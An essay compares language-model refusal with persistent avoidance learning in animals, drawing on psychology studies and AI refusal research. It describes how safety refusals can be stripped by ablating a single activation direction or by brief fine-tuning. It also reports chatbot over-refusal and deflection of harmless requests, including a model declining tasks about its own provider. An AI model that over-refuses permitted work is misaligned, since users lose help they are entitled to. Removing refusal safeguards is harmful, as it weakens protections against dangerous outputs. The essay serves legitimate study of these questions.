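# Does the easy removal of language-model refusals show that refusal is unlike persistent avoidance?

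## What is the comparison between refusal and avoidance, and what is the objection to it?

In research on AI language models, refusal means that a model declines to do what a request asks. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some of those models also refuse harmless ones. A standard example is a programmer's question about how to kill a process, which means stopping a running program. A model may decline to answer because of the word "kill". *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice from chatbots, takes this example and questions about how to kill someone in a video game from a 2024 study by Ray and Bhalani.

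Animals do something that looks similar. An experimenter puts a dog in a box with a low barrier across the middle and turns on a signal a few seconds before a shock runs through the floor. The dog soon learns to jump the barrier at the signal. Solomon (1964) mentions in *Punishment* that many dogs did this reliably after only 5 to 15 training trials. When the experimenter then disconnects the shock for good, the dog keeps jumping, often for a long time. Psychologists call the first stage avoidance learning, which means learning a response that prevents an expected unpleasant outcome. Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the outcome that taught it no longer occurs, and in this dog it is very slow.

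Penalties in training might leave the same kind of lasting caution in a language model. The objection is that people can remove a model's refusals with brief extra training, or by deleting one direction in its internal activity.

### How training produces refusals

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. It does this with a network of many millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the model is answering. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular text, so they change with every request. Changing a model's weights alters its behavior lastingly, while interfering with its activations as it runs alters its behavior only for as long as the interference continues.

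Training adjusts a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and, after each batch, make a small change to the weights, called an update, that slightly improves its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a plain-language essay, explains that this is of little use to most people because few have a half-written article and don't mind how it continues. A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

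Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate example answers, and each update makes those answers more probable. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system grades them. The updates make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, so the model learns only from answers it produces. For a language model, a penalty is only a low score and the resulting update, and using the term doesn't require assuming that the penalty hurts.

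Developers can teach a model to refuse by training it to imitate written examples of polite refusals, by giving it a lower score for answering a dangerous question than for declining, or by doing both. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) describes how companies also build their own policies, such as those on legal liability and brand protection, into the scoring system, so that the model comes to avoid whatever scores badly in a sensitive area.

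Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request, like the one about the process. But much overcaution takes the form of deflection, which means changing the subject or reframing the request without openly refusing or fully answering. In *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a user complains that a chatbot will not engage with ideas even when there is no real-world risk, and adds that it may answer the same question without trouble in a fresh conversation. The weights are presumably the same in both conversations and only the context differs, so context helps to trigger whatever the training left behind.

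### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, is an attempt to describe learned dispositions of that kind. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in the right context. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, applies this to neural networks. Reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, penalty weakens them, and training gradually builds up context-triggered dispositions. Udell also treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs have no influence on what it sees next, which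 would bring models that learned by imitation under the same theory. *Shard theory is it true for humans* gives the usual reason for extending the theory from people to machines, which is that reinforcement often shapes both. None of this is settled, and Udell thought the program would probably not work out and listed facts about human learning that might falsify it.

### The comparison as an argument

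Put as premises and a conclusion, the comparison is short:

1. Penalties teach avoidance.
2. Avoidance is unusually persistent, and often continues long after the penalties have stopped.
3. Developers teach models to refuse by penalizing the answers they do not want.
4. So refusal, including over-refusal, should continue long after the penalties have stopped.

The list is a reconstruction from claims that different people hold, and few authors have stated all of them in print. The claim about persistence comes from animal psychology, and the claim about penalties comes from descriptions of how companies train their models. Shard theory offers a reason to think that one account might fit both a dog and a neural network.

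Of published work, Lee's paper comes closest to making this comparison. It is based on a single 86-turn dialogue in which a model readily analyzed outside companies and institutions but declined comparable tasks about its own provider, with stock phrases such as "this functionality is not available". Lee calls this pattern learned incapacity, after learned helplessness, a condition described by the psychologists Seligman and Maier. In learned helplessness, an animal that has received repeated shocks it cannot control stops trying to escape, even when escape has become possible. According to Lee, low reward works as an "implicit punishment" for engaging with certain topics.

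Learned helplessness is close to avoidance but not the same, because the helpless animal has learned that nothing it does makes a difference, while the dog at the barrier has learned that jumping works. A model that got better scores for refusing is like the dog. Lee offers helplessness only as a metaphor, makes no claim about what goes on inside the model, and leaves replication to later work. One conversation also cannot show how long the behavior would last after a change in training, which is what the comparison with avoidance is about.

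The comparison depends mostly on the premise that avoidance is unusually persistent, which is too strong as a general claim about penalties. Solomon distinguished active from passive avoidance. In active avoidance, an animal learns to do something that prevents a shock, such as running to the far end of an alley within five seconds. In passive avoidance, it learns not to do something, as when a rat that used to run down the alley for food is shocked there and starts staying in the start box. The jumping dog is a case of active avoidance, but penalizing an answer looks more like passive avoidance, where results vary widely. Depending on the strength of the shock and other factors, a punished habit may recover completely, recover in part, or never visibly recover. Solomon thought it irresponsible to call punishment typically temporary or typically permanent.

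Refusal does not fit neatly into passive avoidance either, because a model that withholds an answer still has to produce some text, and training gives it something definite to write. But the dog's avoidance is a famously durable case, so anyone who argues directly from the dog to the model needs a reason to think that refusal belongs in the same category.

Shard theory does not provide that reason. Turner, one of its two originators, argues in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* that a disposition against doing something would probably stay "stubby" and fragile, which is nearly the opposite of what the comparison predicts.

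A better reason is that both behaviors can prevent the experience that would change them. The dog that always jumps never stays on the floor long enough to discover that the shock is off. Similarly, a commenter on LawrenceC's summary of shard theory notes that reinforcement learning does not update an agent on "things which didn't happen". A model that always refuses a certain kind of request never produces an answer for the scoring system to grade. If the developers later decide that answering is fine, on-policy training may have no answers to reinforce.

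### The objection

Refusal is easy to remove deliberately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction in the activations, roughly a pattern of numbers, that governed refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions and had little effect on its other abilities, while adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions. They took this as a sign of the "brittleness" of current safety training. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post on the same finding, describes it as "widely known that safety guardrails can be cheaply fine-tuned away".

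The objection builds on those findings:

1. If training has entrenched a disposition, removing it is costly.
2. Removing refusal is cheap.
3. So training has not entrenched refusal.

If the comparison predicts that refusals will be hard to remove, it is wrong somewhere, but the objection doesn't show where. Neural networks may not retain avoidance the way dogs do. Or they may form very persistent avoidance habits, but refusal isn't one because the model learned it largely by imitating examples. In the second case, penalties might still make other parts of a model's behavior lastingly cautious, and the ease of removing refusals would be poor evidence that they don't.

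The comparison concerns what happens when the penalties stop, whereas the objection concerns what happens when somebody sets out to get rid of the behavior. An animal's avoidance can persist in the first case and end quickly in the second. Suppose an experimenter raises the barrier so that the dog cannot jump. The dog stays where it is, receives no shock, and may give up jumping much sooner than if it had been left alone. Psychologists call this technique response prevention. It blocks the avoidance response so that the subject meets the feared situation and finds it harmless. Quick success would show that the dog had lacked this experience and that somebody had found a way to provide it, not that the jumping had never been persistent.

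The analogy with the models is imperfect. Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance makes it produce the answers it used to withhold, which is at least somewhat like keeping the dog on the floor. Deleting a direction from the activations involves no learning, so it is closer to performing surgery on the dog.

### Three meanings of persistence

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three properties.

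The dog keeps jumping after the penalty stops. To show this, the experimenter turns off the shock, changes nothing else, and counts the jumps. A language model in use has fixed weights, so its tendency to refuse persists only because nothing in the model is changing. A fair test has to continue the training, either on other material or with scores that no longer penalize answering, and measure whether the refusals fade.

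The difficulty of deliberately removing a behavior from a model can be measured by how many updates or examples it takes, or by how much the model has to change. In animals, trying to remove a behavior can even strengthen it at first. Solomon reports that this tends to happen when an animal is shocked for a response it originally learned in order to avoid shock.

Learned behaviors can be hard to remove from neural networks, too. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) reports on a model that learned a visual shortcut during reinforcement learning. The researchers introduced a penalty against the shortcut at different points, then trained for the same number of further steps each time. Their measure of the shortcut fell to 0.60 when they introduced the penalty before the shortcut had appeared, but only to between 0.74 and 0.78 when they did so just as it was appearing. Once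 the shortcut had consolidated, the measure stayed at roughly 0.78 to 0.88. The experiment doesn't test avoidance, because the penalty was used to remove the behavior rather than to create it. But it makes it harder to dismiss the easy removal of refusals as what we should expect of any behavior a network learns through reinforcement.

The third property is return after removal. A behavior may disappear and then come back, with no new penalties or with far less training than it took to instill. Researchers call a fine-tuned model's quick return toward its earlier behavior "rebound" when it happens under training in the opposite direction. A model that stops refusing after a short fine-tuning run may have lost whatever produced its refusals, or may have kept most of it and learned a shallow new habit that masks it. Its answers right after the removal could look the same in both cases.

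A behavior is shallow if a few training updates or a small change to the model will remove it. It is sticky if it persists after the penalty is withdrawn, survives attempts to remove it, or returns after being removed. These three kinds of stickiness are separate findings, so it matters which one is meant. A behavior can be both shallow and sticky. For example, a refusal that vanished after a brief fine-tuning run and reappeared after an even briefer one would be shallow because it was easy to remove and sticky because it came back.

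## How persistent is learned avoidance in animals and people?

The best-known evidence for lasting avoidance comes from experiments that Solomon published in 1953 with Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne, using dogs trained to jump a barrier at a signal to avoid a shock. According to *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), the experimenters then gave the signal repeatedly without any shock. This normally reduces an animal's fear of a signal, but the dogs kept jumping.

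At that point a dog could safely have stayed where it was. Nobody blocked its way or punished it for jumping. Much of the later research uses the same procedure, which Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, calls probably the most common in studies of how people stop avoiding. A volunteer might learn that a shape on a screen comes before a shock and that pressing a button prevents the shock. The experimenter then stops all shocks but leaves the button available, and volunteers often keep pressing it.

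### Why persistence was a puzzle

Behavior that an animal has learned for a reward usually fades when the reward stops. Gross (2006), in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, gives the example of a monkey that has learned to press a button to avoid a bitter drink. It may go on pressing with no visible reward, even if it never tastes the drink again. Most psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century would not accept the obvious explanation, that the monkey presses because pressing prevents the drink, because it explained behavior by an event that had not happened.

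The signal makes the dog's persistence harder to explain. Each time a dog jumps in time, the signal comes and no shock follows, which is ordinarily how an animal loses its fear of a signal. Dymond quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues as writing that "every trial is an extinction trial once avoidance is fully acquired". The dog's successful jumps should therefore have ended its fear.

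### Fear as the motive

Orval Mowrer proposed the first influential solution, two-factor theory, in 1947. The first factor is fear conditioning, in which the dog comes to fear the signal itself after it has preceded the shock several times. The second factor is reward. Jumping gets the dog away from the signal, and the resulting drop in fear rewards the jump. Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product, so his theory could explain the jump by fear and relief, which both occur at the right moment, instead of by an event that never occurred.

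Some evidence suggests that escaping the warning signal helps sustain avoidance. In *Extinción del aprendizaje de evitación* (Vila Carranza, 2020), people trained to avoid a sound stopped making the avoidance response once it no longer ended the warning signal, but continued if it still did.

But the theory does not explain why the jumping persists. If fear drives the jump, and fear of the signal fades when no shock follows it, the jumping should fade too. Krypotos and colleagues count Solomon's dogs among the first evidence that avoidance can continue without fear. That reading assumes that the repeated signals extinguished the dogs' fear, which is doubtful because a dog that jumps promptly never stays until the moment when the shock used to arrive. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, argue more generally that persistent avoidance may simply reflect leftover fear,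 and that researchers cannot tell unless they measure both fear and avoidance.

Rats can learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals with no signal, which is another difficulty for the theory. Its defenders answer that the passage of time can serve as a signal. They may be right, but the theory is much harder to test if nobody can observe the signal or switch it off.

### Expectation, and how avoidance protects it

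Expectancy accounts explain avoidance by what the animal has learned to predict. The dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. When the experimenter disconnects the shock, the first expectation becomes false, but the dog doesn't discover this because it keeps jumping.

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, express this kind of learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an animal waits without protecting itself and no shock comes. In simplified notation, its new estimate that the box is safe should be

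P(safe | no shock) = P(safe) / [P(safe) + q × (1 − P(safe))]

where q is the probability that a dangerous box would also have let that wait pass without a shock. Take an animal that gives the box a 10 percent chance of being safe, and suppose that a dangerous box delivers a shock on half of all unprotected waits, so that q is 0.5. One uneventful wait raises the estimate from 10 to about 18 percent, and five raise it to about 78 percent. But if the animal jumps, it will receive no shock whether the box is safe or dangerous. Then q is 1, and the formula returns the 10 percent it started with. A thousand successful jumps would leave the estimate exactly where it was.

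This does not require the animal to have explicit beliefs. Moutoussis and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a simple learner assigns a good or bad value to each moment of a trial, from the signal (State 1) to the shock (State 6). After a few shocks, the bad value of State 6 spreads backward to the earlier states. The learner then discovers that it can jump to safety from State 1, which becomes less bad because safety now follows it. States 2 to 6 stay bad because the learner rarely visits them again.

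This explains why an experienced avoider can be quite calm when the signal comes and still jump every time, which two-factor theory could not easily account for. The bad values belong to moments the animal no longer reaches. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, describe a similar problem in animals that have come to believe they have no control over a threat. An animal that explores too little never finds out that it could have removed the danger, so it continues to underestimate its control.

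### Relief as a reward

Another possible explanation for the missing reward is that avoiding something bad is itself rewarding. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, tested this by scanning the brains of 16 people as they repeatedly chose between two abstract images. In some trials the choice affected the chance of winning a dollar, and in others the chance of losing one. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to rewards, rose when people won a dollar or avoided losing one. It fell when they lost a dollar or failed to win one.

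Lloyd and Dayan reach a similar view from theories of learning. Getting from danger to safety is an improvement, so it could produce the same kind of learning signal as unexpected food.

Relief probably helps animals learn to avoid. It is less clear that relief explains why they continue, because Kim and colleagues measured responses while people could still lose money. An animal that stopped expecting the shock would also have nothing to be relieved about, so the relief account needs something like the expectancy account to explain why animals keep avoiding after the danger has passed.

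### Habit

The remaining explanation is that avoidance may become a habit. Ball and Gunaydin define avoidance habits as cue-triggered behaviors that no longer depend on their outcome. Their example is a person who checks the lock at first to prevent burglary, then for the brief relief it brings, and eventually just because they are leaving home.

In one experiment that Ball and Gunaydin review, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoided more than healthy volunteers did, but only after a large number of avoidance trials. The two groups did not differ in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that researchers use as a sign of fear. In another experiment they review, rats that had kept practicing avoidance long after learning it were more likely to avoid out of habit afterwards.

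Habit and expectancy lead to different predictions about treatment. A dog that jumps because it expects a shock should stop once it has stayed on the floor and found that no shock comes. A dog that jumps out of habit could learn that no shock comes and still jump. Both explanations are probably right for some animals. Ball and Gunaydin think what looks like a single behavior can have several causes. Neither explanation requires avoidance to last forever.

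### Avoidance that fades

Avoidance often does not last. Moutoussis and colleagues reproduce data from a rodent experiment in which a shock at first followed a light by about ten seconds, and the animals could not escape it. The experimenters then opened the way to safety and turned off the shock at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals left faster and faster, even though no shock came. They kept leaving for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying on the formerly dangerous side past the time when the shock used to come.

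The explanation is that animals sometimes leave a little late and nothing happens, so the next moment in the trial loses some of its negative value. The animal then stays a little longer, which exposes it to more evidence of safety. Moutoussis and colleagues conclude that avoidance can greatly slow the correction of a false fear but cannot preserve the fear indefinitely or make it grow. To explain anxiety disorders, which do persist and grow, they suggest that some people treat an uneventful experience as a near miss. For example, someone who felt anxious in a coffee shop but wasn't ridiculed may decide that they almost were.

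According to Ball and Gunaydin, most animals in these experiments learn that they no longer need to avoid, but a substantial fraction keep avoiding. Dymond describes an experiment with people in which a response that had always prevented the shock lasted longer than one that had worked only some of the time, and a response that had never worked disappeared fastest. This fits the expectancy account, because people whose response always works never get a chance to learn anything else.

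A dog in the shuttle box also gives up very little by jumping. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024) studied rats that had to give up chances to earn food in order to avoid a shock. The hungry rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then a tone began to signal a foot shock, which a rat could avoid by stepping onto a platform, but it could not earn food while it was there. Each of these rats had a partner that received the same tones and shocks but could not prevent them. Because both rats received the same number of shocks, any difference between them would come from the avoiding.

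In their first experiment, the researchers removed the platform and gave the rats four days of tones without shock. They expected the avoiders to lose their fear faster than their partners, because the avoiders had been in control. In a second experiment, they left the platform in place and expected the avoiders to lose their fear more slowly, because they could keep retreating to it. In both experiments, however, freezing, the usual sign of fear in rats, declined at much the same rate in avoiders and partners. In the second, the avoiders used the platform significantly less after a single session. A third experiment added conditioning beforehand and cut the extinction training to two days. The avoiders' freezing fell significantly and their partners' did not, the reverse of what one would expect if avoidance protected fear from extinction.

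López-Moraga and colleagues suggest that avoidance did not interfere with extinction because avoiding had a drawback for the rats. That is plausible, but they did not run a comparison group in which avoiding had no drawback. Their rats also had only two days of avoidance training, which left little time to form a habit. And with about a dozen rats in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that avoidance is persistent by nature.

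Almost all of this evidence concerns active avoidance. Solomon also gives some examples of lasting passive avoidance, in which the animals had a rewarded alternative. When psychologists punished rats for taking one route to food and then opened a new, rewarded route, the rats never took the old one again. In preliminary observations in Solomon's own laboratory, puppies were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When they had only horsemeat, they would starve to death. Solomon thought that a rewarded alternative makes punishment especially effective. This may be relevant to language models, since training often rewards a refusal as well as penalizing an answer.

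### What removes avoidance

If avoidance persists because it hides the evidence of safety, the remedy is to expose the animal to that evidence by preventing the avoidance response. Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this by making the jump unavailable for a while, so that the learner had to pass through every state up to the one where the shock used to be. The values it had learned for those states had to improve only enough for it to start staying of its own accord. Ordinary experience then completed the correction.

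Therapists use the same principle. An OCD patient who fears contamination might touch something dirty and then agree not to wash. Dymond reports that response prevention reliably extinguishes avoidance in people and animals, and that this therapy is the most effective treatment for OCD.

In the laboratory, an experimenter can block avoidance by removing the avoidance button from the screen or just telling volunteers that it no longer works. Information can also act on the fear directly. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone who went into them was very well dressed and that people would mock her looks. She stood outside one for an hour, out of sight, and recorded what people were wearing. Most of them were dressed casually. By her own account, that alone gave her the courage to start going in.

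Punishing avoidance is a less dependable way to stop it. Solomon describes experiments in which Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished them for running. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment was different from what they had learned to avoid. If a rat has learned to run from shock, shocking it for running may only give it another reason to run.

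Psychologists can also stop the avoidance without removing the fear. Dymond mentions procedures in which the subject receives unavoidable shocks until it stops trying to avoid them. It is still afraid, but an observer who looked only at its behavior could not distinguish it from a subject that had learned it was safe.

Some animals keep avoiding even after response prevention, in which they have to sit through the signal unharmed. Ball and Gunaydin cite an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated parts of the brain in rodents like these. The results suggest that such avoidance depends on the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that other research has linked to both habit and OCD. Ball and Gunaydin also report that the amygdala, which is important for learning fear, may no longer be necessary for avoidance after extensive training.

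This bears on the objection that refusal is too easily removed to resemble persistent avoidance. The avoidance in these rodents was among the most persistent kinds, since it continued after the shocks ended and after response prevention. Yet it apparently still depended on one identifiable brain region. If that is right, a behavior can be very persistent under ordinary conditions and still be removed by a small, targeted intervention.

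### How avoidance and fear come back

An animal can stop a behavior and still retain what it learned. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review, concludes that extinction depends mainly on new learning that inhibits the old, rather than on erasing it. The new learning is also tied to the place where it happened. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, explain that after extinction the signal has two meanings, danger and safety, and that context helps determine which one prevails.

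The old behavior can return in several ways:

- Renewal is a return after a change of context. Someone who has lost their fear of public speaking in a therapist's office may find it again at work. The new context can be the one where the fear began or one that the person has never been in before.
- Spontaneous recovery is a return after time has passed, with no new bad experience. A person who gave a speech calmly in spring may be frightened of giving the same speech in autumn.
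- Reinstatement is a return after the subject meets the unpleasant outcome again on its own, without the signal. A student who has overcome the fear of speaking might become afraid again after classmates laugh at her for something else.
- Faster relearning means that when the original penalty resumes, the subject picks up the old response in fewer trials than it needed the first time.

Most of what psychologists know about relapse comes from studies of fear and of behavior learned for rewards. They have studied the return of avoidance much less, but *Renewal of instrumental avoidance in humans* (Urcelay, Symmons and Amos, 2024) examines renewal in people who had learned to avoid a loud noise.

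Relapse seems to depend partly on whether the avoidance response becomes available again. Dymond describes an experiment by Vervliet and Indekeu in which volunteers went through extinction while the avoidance button was unavailable. When the button was available again, they resumed pressing it and some of their fear returned. In a later experiment led by Vervliet, with a similar procedure, avoidance did not recover at a delayed test. In the second of the 2024 rat experiments, a reinstatement session after extinction did not significantly increase avoidance either. Relapse is not guaranteed, but it is common enough that researchers should always check for it.

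When people call avoidance unusually persistent, they are mostly describing the result of one procedure. The experimenter stops the punishment, leaves the avoidance response available, and lets the subject repeat the same trial. Avoidance can last a very long time under these conditions, though it often fades eventually.

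## Is refusal learned the way avoidance is learned?

Language models learn to refuse from three kinds of training signal, which developers usually combine: written refusals to imitate, comparisons that rank a refusal above a harmful answer, and low scores for harmful answers that the model itself produced. Only the low scores resemble the punishment in an avoidance experiment, which the animal brings on by its own behavior.

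### Imitating written refusals

To teach refusal by imitation, developers collect dangerous requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to make that refusal more probable. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), the target answer to every harmful request comes from a list of 20 stock refusals, such as "I'm not able to generate a response for that topic." NVIDIA used more varied refusals for its model Nemotron 3 Nano. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the refusals for requests about self-harm encourage the user to contact a suicide prevention helpline.

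The model does not try harmful answers during this training, and nothing it does has bad consequences. An experimenter could teach a dog the same way by leading it over the barrier on a leash whenever the signal came on, without giving it any shocks.

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that refusal statements in the training answers led models to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in both "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" This made it harder for the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on the reasons for declining, without the refusal statements, reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. A model that declines because of a word is more like an animal with a cue-triggered habit than one that expects a shock.

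Imitation can also teach a model reasons for refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, then records its reasoning and answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the model on that reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. If this works as intended, the resulting refusal is closer to following a rule than to habit or fear.

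### Preferring refusals to harmful answers

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better. In the most common version, direct preference optimization, each update widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. In safety training, the preferred answer is typically a refusal. The developers of one small language model compared a collection of refusals written by people with refusals the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse, and chose the model's own (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026).

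Whether this counts as punishment depends on who wrote the rejected answer. If the model wrote it, training makes the model less likely to repeat something it did. If somebody else wrote both answers, training lowers the probability of a text the model might never have produced.

An answer labeled "safer" can also be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines a widely used dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two answers. A language model judged 82 percent of the "safer" answers to be unsafe. When both answers in a pair are harmful, training on it favors one harmful answer over the other and may not teach refusal at all.

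A better ranking also doesn't guarantee different behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian project, reports three attempts at preference training on models that complied with harmful requests. One attempt paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusals higher almost every time, yet the answers it wrote freely did not change. The developers' explanation is that the training measure compares two fixed texts, while the model's behavior depends on the first word it generates when it writes its own answer. It would be odd to call training a punishment if it left behavior unchanged. However, this is one project with a very small model, and preference training often does change behavior elsewhere.

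### Low scores for the model's own answers

Yuan and colleagues describe the formula that OpenAI used to score GPT-5's own answers in on-policy reinforcement learning. One grader rates safety from 0 to 1, another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the final score is the product of the two. A harmful answer that gives the user everything they asked for gets 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so its final score is 0. To use made-up numbers, a bare refusal might score 0.2 because it is safe but not very helpful, and a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might score 0.6. OpenAI's earlier method scored the model on whether it had correctly refused.

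Whether a score of zero is a missing reward or a punishment hardly matters for the update. Many current methods draw a group of answers to the same request and compare each score with the group's average, a step that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes in detail. An answer that scores 0 when the average is 0.5 becomes less probable, just as it would if it had scored −0.5 and the average were 0.

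Lee had this part of training in mind when using the term "learned incapacity", but a single dialogue cannot show whether low scores, imitation or something else produced its refusals.

Even here, the model's case differs from the dog's. The scoring doesn't require anything like the fear in two-factor theory. A method that compares answers with their group's average also doesn't need a stored estimate of how bad a harmful answer would be, like the bad values in the expectancy account. It only makes that answer unlikely. The network may still have learned to represent something like an expected penalty, but the training method gives no particular reason to assume so.

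### How much of the training is punishment?

The order of training limits how often a model gets a low score for harm. OpenAI's developers first train the model by imitation, so that it behaves correctly from the outset, and then start reinforcement learning. A model that already refuses by then produces few harmful answers to penalize.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) first trained several open models to imitate refusals and harmless answers, mixed with general instruction data. For Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had already safety-trained, imitation cut the share of harmful requests answered unsafely from 15.9 to 1.7 percent, averaged over 60 languages. They then had each model answer requests several times and built comparisons from its answers. After this second stage, Llama's share was 2.0 percent, so imitation had accounted for essentially all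 of the improvement.

Their comparisons for another model, Apertus 8B, may explain why. A harmful request could supply a comparison only if the model refused it at least once and complied at least once, and the model never complied with most of them. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 comparisons concerned harmful requests. The rest trained the model to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

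This is a serious problem for the comparison with avoidance, whose first premise is that refusal is learned from penalties. The dog on the leash would already be jumping when the shocks were turned on, so it would receive very few of them. The experiments that made avoidance famous for its persistence did not use such a dog. Still, Neuwinger and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and commercial developers may penalize a much larger number of harmful answers, especially if they search for requests that get around the model's existing refusals.

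### Refusals before safety training

Models seem to learn some refusals without penalties or deliberate demonstrations. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The base models refused 48 percent of them on average, compared with 90 percent for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless instructions.

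One objection is that the pretraining data contained chatbot text. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its refusals soon spread across the web. Two of the three base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came later, and many of their refusals sounded like a chat model's. If their pretraining data included thousands of chatbot refusals, then they did learn to refuse by imitation, during pretraining and without anyone intending it.

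Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful instructions, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while the chat model built on it gave long, moralizing explanations. When the researchers pushed LLaMA 1 7B's activations toward refusal, it often generated claims that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it. In a comment below the post, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, a model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format, and all of them when the text began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant.

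So chatbot text is probably not the whole explanation. A model that continues a dialogue has to predict what the speaker would say, and assistants in ordinary writing sometimes decline. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The jump from 13 to 100 percent also shows that a single refusal rate means little for a base model, and Kissane and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the exact figures.

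By contrast, Arditi and colleagues state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although they found that the activation pattern behind refusal in chat models already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the base models. Neuwinger and colleagues also report almost no refusal in base models, but their results vary by model. On a test made up mostly of harmless requests that sound risky, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Apertus refused 2 to 3 percent, while the base version of Qwen3.5 refused 28 percent, so a model can evidently be overcautious before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

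The two stages have also become less distinct. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data and that the data for Qwen2 included instruction-following examples. NVIDIA added material in the style of supervised fine-tuning to the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano. Some researchers deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines to take part. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that with pretraining on text with added reflections about safety, the success rate of attacks on the base model fell from 9.9 to 2.9 percent, and to 1.0 percent in a second version.

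The text used in pretraining may affect how well a model's refusals last. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models trained on either ordinary web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining and then given matched fine-tuning. Later preference training on people's choices between chatbot answers reduced refusals by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text models and 6.8 points in the safety-text models. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model's refusals do not all depend on the last and most visible stage of training.

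The source of base models' refusals matters more for the comparison with avoidance than their exact rate. A base model's answers have never been scored, so if it refuses, it does so because refusal is a likely continuation of the text. Later training strengthens this existing response. The dog could also jump before anyone shocked it, but it had no tendency to jump at that particular signal until the shocks created one.

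### Should a prohibition last?

Even if models did learn refusal mostly from low scores, Alex Turner's argument in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* implies that refusal would still be fragile. He starts with a baby that learns to drink juice when it is in front of the baby. Later, with juice nearby, the baby turns to look at it and then drinks, which teaches the baby to turn. Later still, the baby bumbles around until it comes near the juice, and learns to go where the juice is. Each step brings the baby back to juice, which rewards it again, so the disposition extends to earlier and earlier moments and eventually becomes part of the child's planning.

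A prohibition on killing people does not grow like this. An agent that refrains from killing may receive a little reinforcement, because things went better than it predicted, but refraining does not lead it to another occasion for refraining. The prohibition stays simple while the agent's other goals become more sophisticated, and the agent may find plans that serve those goals and get around the prohibition. Turner's remedy is to teach the agent to want to protect people. He presents all this as a guess based on intuition, without an experiment.

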